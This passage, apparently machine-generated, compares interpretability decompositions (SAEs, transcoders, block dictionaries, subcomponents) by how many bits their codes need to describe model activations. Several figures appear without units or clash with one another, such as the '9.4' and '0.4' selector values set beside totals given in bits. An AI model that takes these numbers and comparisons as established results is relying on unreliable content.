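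For descriptions of activations, simple rounding is another useful baseline. Keeping 80% of the variance was enough for DINOv3 to classify images. Shannon's formula implies that an ideal code with no dictionary of concepts would need at most about 890 bits to describe the 768 numbers at that accuracy. A decomposition that needs more bits than this has not usefully compressed the activations. Fel and colleagues' comparison of blocks and single directions already covers several parts of the procedure, including four tolerances, four dictionary sizes and activations held out from training. But they used one code throughout, so they did not test whether the advantage of blocks depends on the choice of code.

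By this standard, the subcomponents and the smaller transcoders can't be ranked, even if both stay within the same tolerance. The subcomponents have the shorter message when the code names a set, but the transcoders have the shorter one when each unit has its own index. Adding one bit per 1,000 active numbers to the set code gives 1,561 bits for the subcomponents and 1,272 for the transcoders. Including the selectors gives 9.4 for the subcomponents and 0.4 for the transcoders.

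The case for transcoders over SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs is stronger if the receiver has the MLP's input. At the same dictionary size, L0 and accuracy, the latents' values make the SAE's message longer under either formula. Counting the selectors doesn't help the SAE, because its encoder reads the output that the receiver must reproduce. Counting active numbers favors the SAE only if the count leaves out the SAE's read directions. A joint code could still reverse the result, but only if it saved about 7 of the 11.4 bits per latent for the SAE and none for the transcoder.
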